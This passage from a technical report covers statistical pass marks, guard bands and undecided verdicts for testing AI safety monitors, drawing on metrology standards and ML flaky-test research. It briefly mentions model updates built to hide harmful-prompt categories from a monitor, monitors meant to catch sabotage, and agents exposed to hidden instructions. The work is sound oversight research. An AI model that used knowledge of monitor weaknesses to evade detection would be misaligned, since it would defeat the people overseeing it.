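Resetting the threshold to fit the harmless scores restores the false positive rate, but detection depends on where the problem scores have moved. After the resets in Shire and Kim's first phase, detection ranged from 35% to 72%. It was close to or above the rate before the update in every result except the two for the Mistral update.

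Resetting the threshold also did not undo the effect of the updates that Shire and Kim built to hide one category of harmful prompt. In eight of the models given the stronger attack, detection of that category was still at least 10 percentage points lower after the reset.

With labelled problem cases, developers can instead set the threshold to limit the miss rate. Conformal risk control and the high-confidence method can both do this, because the miss rate never rises as the threshold becomes more lenient. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems and kept the miss rate within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. E-valuator has no equivalent guarantee for misses.

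Limiting both false alarms and missed failures may leave no acceptable threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which covers monitors for robots, tests each candidate threshold with two binomial calculations, one using the number of successful runs that raised an alarm and the other using the number of failed runs that had raised no alarm by the time of failure. The method picks the threshold that catches the most failures in time among those that pass both tests, and sets no threshold if none passes.

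If the developers in the running example fix a single threshold in advance, the same calculations apply. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 1% and the catch rate at least 90%, they could accept at most four alarms on 1,000 harmless cases and four misses on 100 planted ones. A monitor that caught 92 planted cases and raised ten false alarms would meet neither condition.

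## Setting the pass mark and handling borderline results

If a monitor has to catch 90% of problem cases, a test might allow only four misses in 100 planted cases, so that a monitor below 90% is less likely to pass by luck. Developers can set the pass mark above, at or below the required rate, depending on which wrong result they most want to avoid. Engineers make the same choice when they check manufactured parts against a specification, and metrology, the science of measurement, has standard methods for making it.

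### The requirement and the pass mark

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The interval between them is the guard band. For a monitor, the tolerance limit is the required catch rate and the acceptance limit is the pass mark.

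With simple acceptance, the two limits are equal, as in the running example so far, where both are 90%. An item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of falling short of the requirement, assuming symmetric errors and no other information about the item.

Guarded acceptance makes the pass mark stricter than the requirement, so a pass is strong evidence that the requirement is met. Guarded rejection uses a more lenient pass mark to make a failure strong evidence that it is not met. OIML illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. If a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

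A developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor will usually want guarded acceptance, because nobody sees the problems that a poor monitor misses. Guarded rejection is more suitable when the monitor seems to have got worse and the developer is deciding whether to undo an expensive update.

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking whether something meets a specification, recommends keeping measurement uncertainty out of the requirement. The release check in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* combines the two in one pass mark. Early builds completed about 92% to 95% of tasks, and the developers set the pass mark at 80% to leave a margin of 12 to 15 percentage points. As a result, a reader can't tell what completion rate users need, and the developers would not know how far to raise the pass mark if they later ran a larger test with less noise.

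### A guard band for the running example

Suppose the developers want a monitor with a true catch rate of exactly 90% to pass at most 5% of the time. Monitors with lower rates will then pass even less often. Using the normal approximation, the pass mark is

required rate + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the required rate and n is the number of planted cases. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with a probability of 5%. With 100 cases, the formula gives 90% + 1.645 × 3%, or 94.9%, so the monitor must catch 95.

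The approximation is rough here because misses are few and their distribution is lopsided. Under the binomial distribution, a monitor with a true rate of 90% catches 95 or more cases out of 100 in 5.8% of tests, and 96 or more in 2.4%. A strict 5% limit therefore requires at least 96 catches, or at most four misses. With 1,000 cases, the formula gives a pass mark of 916, and the actual risk of passing such a monitor is 4.9%.

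The table shows how often monitors with different true catch rates would pass.

| Planted cases | Catches needed | True rate 88% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 2% | 6% | 18% | 44% | 79% |
| 400 | 370 | under 1% | 5% | 40% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 916 | under 1% | 5% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 100 cases, the guard band cuts the chance of a false pass from 16% to 0.3% for a monitor with a true rate of 86%. But it also cuts the chance of passing from 82% to 18% for a monitor with a true rate of 92%.

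More data narrows the guard band, from 4.9 percentage points with 100 cases to 2.5 with 400 and 1.6 with 1,000. Even so, a monitor with a true rate of 92% would need about 2,200 independent cases to pass 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would need only about 200. If planted cases are expensive, developers may find it cheaper to improve the monitor than to show that it is slightly better than required.

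ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, expresses guard bands as multiples of the expanded uncertainty, which is usually two standard deviations. For the monitor tested on 100 cases, the expanded uncertainty is 6 percentage points. A guard band of 0.83 times this uncertainty keeps the risk of false acceptance below 5% and gives a pass mark of 95. A guard band equal to the uncertainty keeps the risk below 2.5% and gives a pass mark of 96. ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the rule before any measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

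Simple acceptance can also be reasonable if the uncertainty is small enough. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, allows it if the rule also limits the uncertainty. Developers could keep the pass mark at 90% but require at least 900 planted cases, so that the expanded uncertainty is at most about 2 points. A monitor with a true rate of 88% would then pass about 3% of the time, down from 33% with 100 cases. A monitor exactly at the requirement would still pass about half the time.

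### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

Metrologists call the risk of a false pass the consumer's risk and the risk of a false failure the producer's risk. OIML gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet their specification. After inspection with a narrow guard band, the factory accepts 84 resistors, one of which is outside the specification. This reduces the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%, but seven of the 16 rejected resistors are good.

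The balance for monitors depends on how many are close to the requirement. The table compares four tests using the earlier example of 1,000 updates, 50 of which lower a monitor's true catch rate to 85% while the rest leave it at 92%.

| Catches needed | Damaged monitors that pass | Sound monitors that do not pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 5 | 171 |
| 95 of 100 | fewer than 1 | 779 |
| 900 of 1,000 | fewer than 1 | about 10 |
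| 916 of 1,000 | fewer than 1 | about 280 |

With 100 cases, the guard band prevents about five false passes but causes about 600 more false failures. Few developers would accept that trade-off. A test with 1,000 cases and no guard band produces fewer errors of both kinds.

The larger test works so well without a guard band because this example has no monitors just below the requirement. A monitor with a true rate of 89% would reach 900 catches about 17% of the time, but 916 less than 1% of the time. Developers who have recorded their monitors' past catch rates can estimate how often monitors fall just below the requirement and choose a guard band accordingly. Developers without such records can use a guard band to protect against false passes even if many of their monitors are just below the requirement.

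### A third verdict

If the only verdicts are pass and fail, a monitor that narrowly misses the pass mark gets the same result as one that is clearly inadequate. The developers could instead pass a monitor that catches at least 95 of 100 cases, fail one that catches 84 or fewer, and call anything in between undecided. A monitor with a true detection rate of 90% would then pass about 6% of the time and fail about 4%.

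| True catch rate | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 1% | 13% | 87% |
| 86% | under 1% | 67% | 32% |
| 90% | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| 92% | 18% | 81% | under 1% |
| 94% | 44% | 56% | under 1% |
| 96% | 79% | 21% | under 1% |

Under this rule, the first result in the running example, 92 catches, is undecided, and the second, 84 catches, is a failure. The developers would have known from the first month that 92 catches did not establish a 90% catch rate.

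The word "fail" can mean that a monitor falls short of the requirement or only that the test has not shown that it meets it. In one UKAS example, a metal container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kPa. Its measured strength is 495.2 kPa, which gives a 73% chance that it meets the requirement. The rule requires a 95% chance, so the laboratory rejects a container that is probably good enough. Similarly, if a monitor makes 92 catches out of 100, there is about a 69% chance that its true rate is at least 90%, assuming every rate was equally likely before the test. A test report should therefore state which meaning of "fail" it uses.

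ILAC describes a rule with four verdicts, which splits the borderline range into a conditional pass and a conditional fail. With the limits above, the monitor would get a conditional pass for 90 to 94 catches and a conditional fail for 85 to 89. These labels preserve more information, but when the count is close to 90, either one could be wrong nearly half the time.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* also has a middle verdict. A build that meets all five pass marks goes ahead, one that scores below 70% of any pass mark is rejected outright, and engineers review the rest. The review zone lies only below the pass mark, so a build that just reaches the mark by luck passes without review. The width of the zone also doesn't depend on how uncertain the scores are. The pass mark for safety tests is 95%, so a build is rejected outright only if it passes fewer than 66.5% of them. Engineers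 would therefore review a build that passed 70%, although chance could hardly explain such a large shortfall in a test of reasonable size.

### What to do with an undecided result

ISO recommends assessing items in two stages where possible. This makes items that just meet a requirement more likely to pass, but it also makes items that just miss it slightly more likely to pass. The standard has no rule for what to do if the result is still inconclusive, so developers have to write their own before testing.

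Suppose the testers respond to an undecided result by adding 300 new planted cases and passing the monitor if it catches at least 370 of all 400. A monitor that truly catches 90% of cases has about a 6% chance of passing with the first pass mark alone and 5% with the second alone. Because it has two opportunities to pass, its overall chance is nearly 10%.

Raising the first pass mark from 95 to 97 brings the overall chance back to about 6%. The full procedure would then be:

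1. Test the monitor on 100 planted cases. Pass it if it catches 97 or more, and fail it if it catches 84 or fewer.
2. Otherwise, test it on 300 new cases. Pass it if it has caught at least 370 of the 400 in total.
3. If it has not, don't approve it. Keep using the previous monitor if that one still meets the requirement, or add human review until a better one is ready. Don't add a third batch.

A monitor with a true rate of 92% would pass about 41% of the time, compared with 18% in the single test of 100 cases. It would nearly always need the second stage, so its test would use about 390 cases on average. The first stage would usually be enough to pass a monitor with a true rate of 98% or fail one with a true rate of 80%, and either test would use about 140 cases on average.

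ISO also calls for checking that the results of the two stages are consistent. If a monitor catches 94 of the first 100 cases but only 240 of the next 300, combining the counts would hide a large difference. The developers should first find out whether the new cases are harder or something in the monitoring system has changed.

The second stage can also use a different method, but that method needs testing too. *SFGA* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a set of training data is worth buying. It starts with statistical measurements that take little computation. If a confidence interval crosses a limit, or the measurements are too noisy or disagree, one language model argues for buying the data, another argues against, and a third decides. On 60 synthetic cases, the system was right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the statistics alone and 83% when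 every case went to debate.

However, the debates were unreliable. When the researchers swapped which side spoke first, 52% of the verdicts changed. The system had also sent 50 of the 60 cases to debate, so the third verdict saved little work. Developers who refer undecided monitors to a person or a language model should find out how often that reviewer reaches the same verdict twice.

### An undecided benchmark

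*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) applied a three-way rule to a test of whether AI models know the rules Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions and tested 28 models on them between July and October 2026. A program marked each response against an answer key. Five questions had no settled answer, so accuracy was calculated from the other 137.

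Before running any model, Epstein planned to check whether the leading model met a set accuracy limit. The verdict would be that models fail if the whole 95% confidence interval for the leading model's accuracy was below the limit, and that they pass if the whole interval was above it. If the interval crossed the limit, the benchmark would need more questions.

The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of the 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The limit was 90% in the original plan and is now 95%. The interval contains both limits, so the verdict is undecided under either. Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would be enough to put the whole interval below 95%.

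To pass at the 95% limit, a model would need at least 136 correct answers out of 137. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would get that many only about a quarter of the time. At its present size, the benchmark would therefore be inconclusive for most models that comfortably meet the limit.

Two errors in the answer keys could also change the verdict. If one of the leading model's 127 answers marked correct had matched a wrong key, correcting it would move the interval to between 86.2% and 95.5%, and the verdict would still be undecided. Correcting two such errors would move the interval to between 85.3% and 94.9%, and the verdict would be that models fail.

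Such errors are a realistic concern because Epstein had already found a wrong key. The question was about how long to continue preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, and the key came from a 2017 article that a later guideline had replaced. The program had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. Before the correction, the leading model had 126 correct answers, and one more wrong key would have changed the verdict to a failure. No independent clinician has yet reviewed the keys. The confidence interval allows for the choice of questions but not for wrong keys, just as a guard band for a monitor does not allow for an unreliable grader.

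Epstein raised the limit from 90% to 95% on 7 September 2026, after seeing results from an earlier version, because he thought one error in ten was too many for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He may well be right, but the change made the test harder to pass. Epstein also discloses that a verdict of failure would lead him to continue the project.

The change has not affected the verdict so far, but it could as the benchmark grows. If a larger version gave an interval from 91% to 94%, the leading model would pass under the original limit and fail under the new one. Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the limit before testing. If they have a good reason to change it later, they can report the verdict under both limits and test the new one on fresh cases.

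Epstein acknowledges two other weaknesses in the rule. It sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the result after every addition would make a verdict by chance more likely. It also tests whichever of the 28 models has the highest score, and that model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. A developer who tries several monitors and keeps the best has the same problem, and should test the chosen monitor on cases that weren't used to choose it.

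### Reporting how far a verdict holds

Developers can report the range of requirements that would give the same verdict, so that readers who would have chosen a different requirement can tell whether the verdict would still hold.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, did this for most of 20 tests of Laya, a small model that chooses between written options. In one test, accuracy with 12 options had to be at least 90% of accuracy with two. A version the researchers had trained further kept 94%, with an interval from 91% to 96%. It would have passed with any limit up to 91% and failed with any limit above 94%.

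Another test required a prediction of the original model's accuracy to be correct to within five percentage points. The original model passed, but would have failed with a limit of 4.8 points. Khan and colleagues advise readers to treat results this close to the limit as unsettled.

In most of their tests with a confidence interval, a model passed only if the whole interval was on the right side of the limit, but it failed whenever the measured value was on the wrong side. A model exactly at the limit would therefore fail about half the time and almost never pass. This rule is reasonable for a cautious developer, as long as readers know that a failure needs less evidence than a pass.

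For the running example, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the ranges are approximately:

| Result | Pass if the required rate is | Undecided | Fail if the required rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | up to 86% | between 86% and 96% | above 96% |
| 920 of 1,000 | up to 90.4% | between 90.4% and 93.4% | above 93.4% |

Both tests gave 92%, but only the larger one supports a claim that the monitor meets a 90% requirement. Even there, 90% is close to the edge of the test's range, so the same result would not show whether the monitor meets a 91% requirement.

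These ranges cover only chance variation in the cases. Developers can also report how many labels would have to be wrong to change the verdict, as Epstein did.

### Does a guard band only move the cliff?

Even with a guard band, the verdict changes suddenly at the pass mark. If the pass mark is 95, a monitor that catches 94 cases fails and one that catches 95 passes, although this difference is no more meaningful than the one between 89 and 90. A monitor with a true rate of 95% passes only about 62% of the time, so its verdict will often change from one test to the next.

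With a pass mark of 90, the verdict depends on chance for monitors with true rates around 90%, including some that fall short of the requirement. Raising the mark to 95 means that monitors that fall short rarely pass. Verdicts are still unstable, but mostly for monitors that comfortably meet the requirement, and a good monitor that misses the mark usually needs more testing.

The third verdict also makes it much rarer for an unchanged monitor to pass one test and fail another. If developers test a monitor with a true rate of 90% twice, using 100 new cases each time and a single pass mark of 90, it will get one pass and one fail about 49% of the time. If it instead passes at 95 or above and fails at 84 or below, this happens about 0.5% of the time. Most of the other pairs include at least one undecided result, so the developers know they need more evidence.

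The 5% risk used in these calculations is a choice. OIML treats setting limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error, and a company that relies heavily on one monitor may want a smaller risk of a false pass. Some tests don't need a verdict. UKAS notes that a laboratory can report a measurement and its uncertainty and leave the decision to the customer. Developers could do the same with a monitor's catch rate, but whoever decides whether to deploy the monitor would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

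## What a looser threshold costs

Developers can reduce false failures by loosening the threshold instead of collecting more data. In the running example, if the pass mark were lowered from 90 catches to 85, a monitor with a true catch rate of 92% would almost never fail. But a monitor with a true rate of 86% would pass 68% of the time, up from 16%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 updates, 50 of which lower a monitor's true catch rate from 92% to 85%, the lower mark cuts false failures from 171 to about 6 and raises false passes from 5 to about 28. The developers avoid about seven false failures for each extra false pass, so the change is worthwhile only if a false pass does less harm than seven false failures. A false failure may waste a few days of work. A false pass can leave a weak monitor in service for months, and if the monitor is meant to catch sabotage, this could easily do more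 harm than seven false failures.

### Flaky tests in machine learning

Software engineers have measured this trade-off in tests of machine learning code. These tests typically train a small model and check that its accuracy is above a fixed bound. Training involves randomness, so accuracy varies between runs, and a test with a tight bound can fail even when the code has not changed.

*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 75 cases from 20 projects in which developers had dealt with a flaky test. In 45 of them, the cause was randomness in the algorithm. Developers most often changed the threshold, which they did in 15 cases. In one, a model's accuracy under attack had to stay below 0.06 but occasionally went above it, so the developers raised the limit to 0.07. In 12 cases developers fixed the random seed, which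 makes each run use the same random numbers, and in 10 they removed or disabled the test.

Nine of the remedies repaired a real fault in the code under test, such as mishandled floating-point values or threads that ran in an unpredictable order. None of the nine involved a test that was flaky because of the algorithm's randomness. A developer who loosened the threshold without looking for the cause could have hidden any of these faults.

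### Loosening a bound with FLEX

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) turns the most common remedy into a statistical method. Its tool, also called FLEX, runs a flaky test 100 times and records the value that the test compares with its bound. Suppose this value is an error, so a high value fails the test. Later runs would exceed the highest of the 100 recorded errors about 1% of the time on average. To make failures rarer than that, FLEX has to estimate how far later errors could exceed the recorded ones.

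It does this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that people also use to study floods and market crashes. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high cut-off T approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If a share s of all values exceeds T, then

Pr(value > T + y) ≈ s × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. As ξ approaches 0, the right-hand side becomes s × exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

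Suppose 10% of errors exceed 0.05 and the tail above that point is exponential with σ = 0.02. If the bound is 0.05 + y, correct code fails only 0.1% of the time when 0.1 × exp(−y/0.02) = 0.001. This gives y ≈ 0.092, so the bound should be about 0.142.

If the fitted tail doesn't match the data, FLEX collects more results, up to 3,000. When the tail is heavy (ξ well above 0), the calculated bound can be too large to be useful. FLEX then estimates a bound by resampling the observed extremes, or recommends rerunning the test whenever it fails.

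One test in pyPESTO, a parameter-estimation library, failed in 17 of 500 runs with a bound of 0.1. From 100 results, FLEX estimated that 99.9% of runs would pass with a bound of 0.2. A million further runs were consistent with this estimate, and the developers accepted the change.

Dutta and colleagues tried FLEX on 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. It proposed a new bound for 19 and reruns for nine. It left the other seven unchanged because their bounds were already looser than those it would have set. The researchers sent 19 of these 28 fixes to the projects' developers, who accepted nine, rejected six and had not yet decided on four.

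Some of the rejections show that loosening a threshold can hide a real bug. FLEX assumes that the code is correct, so it treats every failure as chance. A test in Microsoft's Hummingbird library checked that two versions of a model gave the same predictions, with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001. FLEX proposed a tolerance of about 3.27, but the developers investigated and found a real bug. In another project, FLEX recommended rerunning a test whose failures came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which parallel operations finish.

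Developers who base a monitor's pass mark on its past results take the same risk. If a fault sometimes stops the monitor from reading long transcripts, its catches might vary between 70 and 92. To make failures rare, the developers would have to set the pass mark at around 70, and the test would no longer reveal the fault.

FLEX's other remedy, rerunning a failed test, also makes the test less strict. If a fault makes a test fail half the time and developers accept a pass in any of three runs, the faulty code will pass 87.5% of the time.

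### Tightening a bound with FASER

Two years later, in *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues studied the opposite problem. Developers often chose bounds so loose that their tests missed errors. The researchers measured this with mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate faults into a program, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign.

Their tool, FASER, runs the test 100 times on the original code and 100 times on each faulty version. It discards faults that crash the program or don't clearly change the distribution of results. For any bound, it can then estimate the probability p that correct code passes and the average share f of faulty runs that fail. It looks for the bound that maximises

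α × p + (1 − α) × f,

with the condition that p must be above 99%. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much it matters to avoid flaky failures compared with detecting faults.

FASER estimates p cautiously because it has only 100 runs. If the results look normally distributed, it uses 1/(6k²) as the upper limit on the chance of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations. A 99% pass rate then requires a bound about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for an exactly normal distribution. When the researchers ran ten tests 10,000 times each with the new bounds, the tests passed 99.88% of the time on average.

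The table shows the trade-off for a test of an attack on a classifier. The attack is supposed to reduce the classifier's accuracy, so the test fails if accuracy stays above the bound.

| Bound on accuracy | Correct code passes | Faulty runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original) | in all 100 runs | 77% |
| 0.29 (FASER's choice) | about 99% (estimate) | 88% |
| 0.18 | about 84% (estimate) | 95% |

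Loosening the bound from 0.18 to 0.29 lowers the detection rate by 7 percentage points but prevents most flaky failures. Loosening it further to 0.50 lowers the detection rate by another 11 points and prevents almost no additional failures, because the highest accuracy in 100 runs of the correct code was 0.24.

Xia and colleagues applied FASER to 87 tests from 22 projects. None of the tests was flaky with its existing bound. In 23 of them, a tighter bound raised the share of faults detected by at least 5 percentage points, and the average for these tests rose from 36% to 52%. One test, from the dialogue project ParlAI, had detected none of the faults and now detected 26%. Developers accepted 14 of the 19 changes the researchers proposed and rejected none. The developers of one project, DeepChem, said they had chosen loose bounds because they had wasted time on spurious failures from flaky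 tests.

A tighter bound would have made little difference to the other 64 tests. In one of them, only 1.7% of the faulty results lay between the highest correct result and the existing bound. Likewise, the harm from loosening a monitor's threshold depends on how many bad results lie between the old threshold and the new one. Even the tightened tests missed about half of the faulty runs. The deliberate faults also may not resemble programmers' real mistakes.

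Two of the 14 accepted tests later failed, across thousands of runs. One failed because of a faulty code change that also broke many other tests. The other failed after a code change shifted its results, much as a model update can shift a monitor's scores, and the developers reset the bound.

### When random results give steady verdicts

Newer evidence suggests that tests of random results need not be flaky. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) turned advice from a statistics textbook into 17 automated checks for Bayesian models. They paired the checks with models to make 123 tests and ran each test 200 times. Randomness could in theory change the result of 14 of the 17 checks, but only six of the 123 tests, all involving complex models, gave different results across their 200 runs.

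Some flaky tests may have escaped notice. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has about an 82% chance of passing all 200. The tests also included models that experts had designed to be correct and others with deliberate errors, so many results were probably far from the threshold.

A test that gives consistent results can still miss faults. When Jarma and colleagues introduced ordinary programming errors into the models, most of the faulty versions crashed before the checks could produce a result, so the study provides little evidence of how well these checks detect subtle faults. It does suggest that developers can often make a test more consistent by choosing a better statistical check, without loosening the threshold.

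### A stricter setting for releases

In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated the same trade-off for decisions about releasing a new version of an AI system. Their software estimates the probability that the new version's success rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. It blocks the release if this probability is at least 80%. Below that, it sends the new version to a human reviewer if the probability is at least 40% on the strict setting, or 50% on the looser one.

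In the simulations, the old version succeeded on 80% to 90% of cases, depending on their category. The new version was five percentage points worse, unchanged or five percentage points better. The table gives the results for the strict setting.

| Cases per version | Worse systems released | Unchanged systems reviewed or blocked | Better systems reviewed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.0% | 48.6% | 28.5% |
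| 50 | 34.5% | 39.3% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 30.0% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 22.2% | 23.8% | 0.6% |

Across all test sizes, the looser setting raised the share of worse systems released from 22.2–35.1% to 29.8–43.9%. It lowered the share of unchanged systems blocked or sent to review from 23.8–48.6% to 17.0–39.4%. Both settings used the same simulated results, so the difference came entirely from the review threshold.

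The looser setting removed most of the software's advantage over a simple rule that released any version whose measured success rate was at most three points lower. That rule let through 29.3% to 41.8% of the worse systems, about the same share as the software did at the looser setting.

Suppose one update in ten makes a system worse. Over 1,000 updates, the strict setting would prevent roughly eight bad releases and stop another 60 to 80 unchanged systems. Most of the stopped systems only go to a reviewer. With 200 cases, the strict setting sent 21% of unchanged systems to review and blocked fewer than 3%. The simulation doesn't cover the reviewers' decisions, so it can't show how many of the worse systems they would release.

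### Why fix a line in advance?

These figures assume that people follow the rule. But a developer who wants to release a system can nearly always find a plausible reason to dismiss a failed test, because an unlucky sample, an outdated threshold, a wrong label or a broken run can make a sound monitor fail.

In the example of 1,000 updates with a pass mark of 90, a team that dismissed every failure would be right 79% of the time. It would be slow to discover its mistakes because problems that a monitor misses raise no alarm, so it would come to believe that ignoring failures was safe.

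Careful developers can make a similar mistake by checking only the missed cases for flaws. Suppose a monitor catches 86 of 100 planted cases, and the developers decide that five of the 14 misses were unfair and drop them. The monitor has now caught 86 of 95, or 90.5%, and passes. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but some of the 86 caught cases may also have been flawed, and nobody checked them. To avoid this, developers can write the rule for excluding cases before the test and have someone apply it without knowing which cases the monitor caught.

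Gao kept to such a rule in the test of agents exposed to hidden instructions. The plan required at least 40 problem cases, but the test produced 38. Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient" and did not add cases or repeat any runs. The test of web-browsing agents also fell short, with 28 of the required 29 harmless cases.

Two missing cases barely change the standard error. For a catch rate of 50%, it is 8.1 percentage points with 38 cases and 7.9 with 40. Gao could have argued that 38 was enough, or run a few more attempts. But a researcher who can add runs after seeing the results can also stop when the results look good, and readers could not tell whether this had happened.

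Keeping the label did little harm, because the main findings didn't depend on the two missing cases. The monitor raised too many false alarms at the 10% setting, and adding the model's activations to the visible record did not improve detection. Gao also published the measured rates and described the 80% pass mark as a rule for this project, so readers with other requirements can judge for themselves.

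A fixed plan still allows corrections. Gao's original code raised an alarm when a score was at or above the threshold, although the statistical guarantee required a score strictly above it. Gao corrected this after the test, disclosed the change and confirmed that it altered none of the verdicts. Readers can assess a correction like this more easily than a change to the limit itself, such as the one in AusClinBench.

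### Failures that people learn to ignore

False failures can also teach people to ignore a strict threshold. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) reports that 84% of changes from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73% of developers surveyed said that a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) found that developers who encounter flaky tests more often may be more likely to ignore failures that could be genuine.

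Ignoring intermittent failures can let real faults reach customers. One engineer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) described intermittent failures that came from memory faults. People dismissed them as flaky, and the faults came to light at customers' sites.

Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms on medical equipment. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey on alarm fatigue, compared nurses by the share of their alarms that needed no action. Nurses averaged a fatigue score of 27.6 when this share was below 30% and 35.4 when it was above 70%. In an interview for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse described a colleague who did not notice a patient's sudden fall in blood pressure in time because the alarm was on silent.

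Much of this evidence is self-reported, and none of it comes from teams that test AI monitors. The nurses' survey can't show that false alarms caused the fatigue. Still, the findings from software and hospitals agree, and even a moderate tendency to ignore failures would matter.

In the example of 1,000 updates, a pass mark of 90 produces 216 failures, and developers who investigate all of them find 45 of the 50 damaged monitors. A pass mark of 85 produces only about 27 failures, and investigating all of those finds about 22 damaged monitors. If developers would investigate only a random 40% of the 216 failures, they would find about 18 damaged monitors, fewer than with the looser mark. The stricter mark finds more only if they investigate at least about half of its failures, or more than 100.

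A larger test mostly avoids this dilemma. With 1,000 planted cases, both kinds of error are rare in this example, even without a guard band.

If developers can't run a larger test, they can adapt FASER's method to measure how often a looser mark would pass a faulty monitor that the old mark would have failed. They would damage copies of the monitor on purpose, for example by cutting long transcripts short, removing part of its instructions or restoring an outdated alarm threshold. They would then test the original and the damaged copies repeatedly on fresh planted cases and count how often each one passes at different marks. If the damaged copies rarely score between the old mark and the new one, the looser mark would let few extra faulty monitors through, at least for those kinds of damage.
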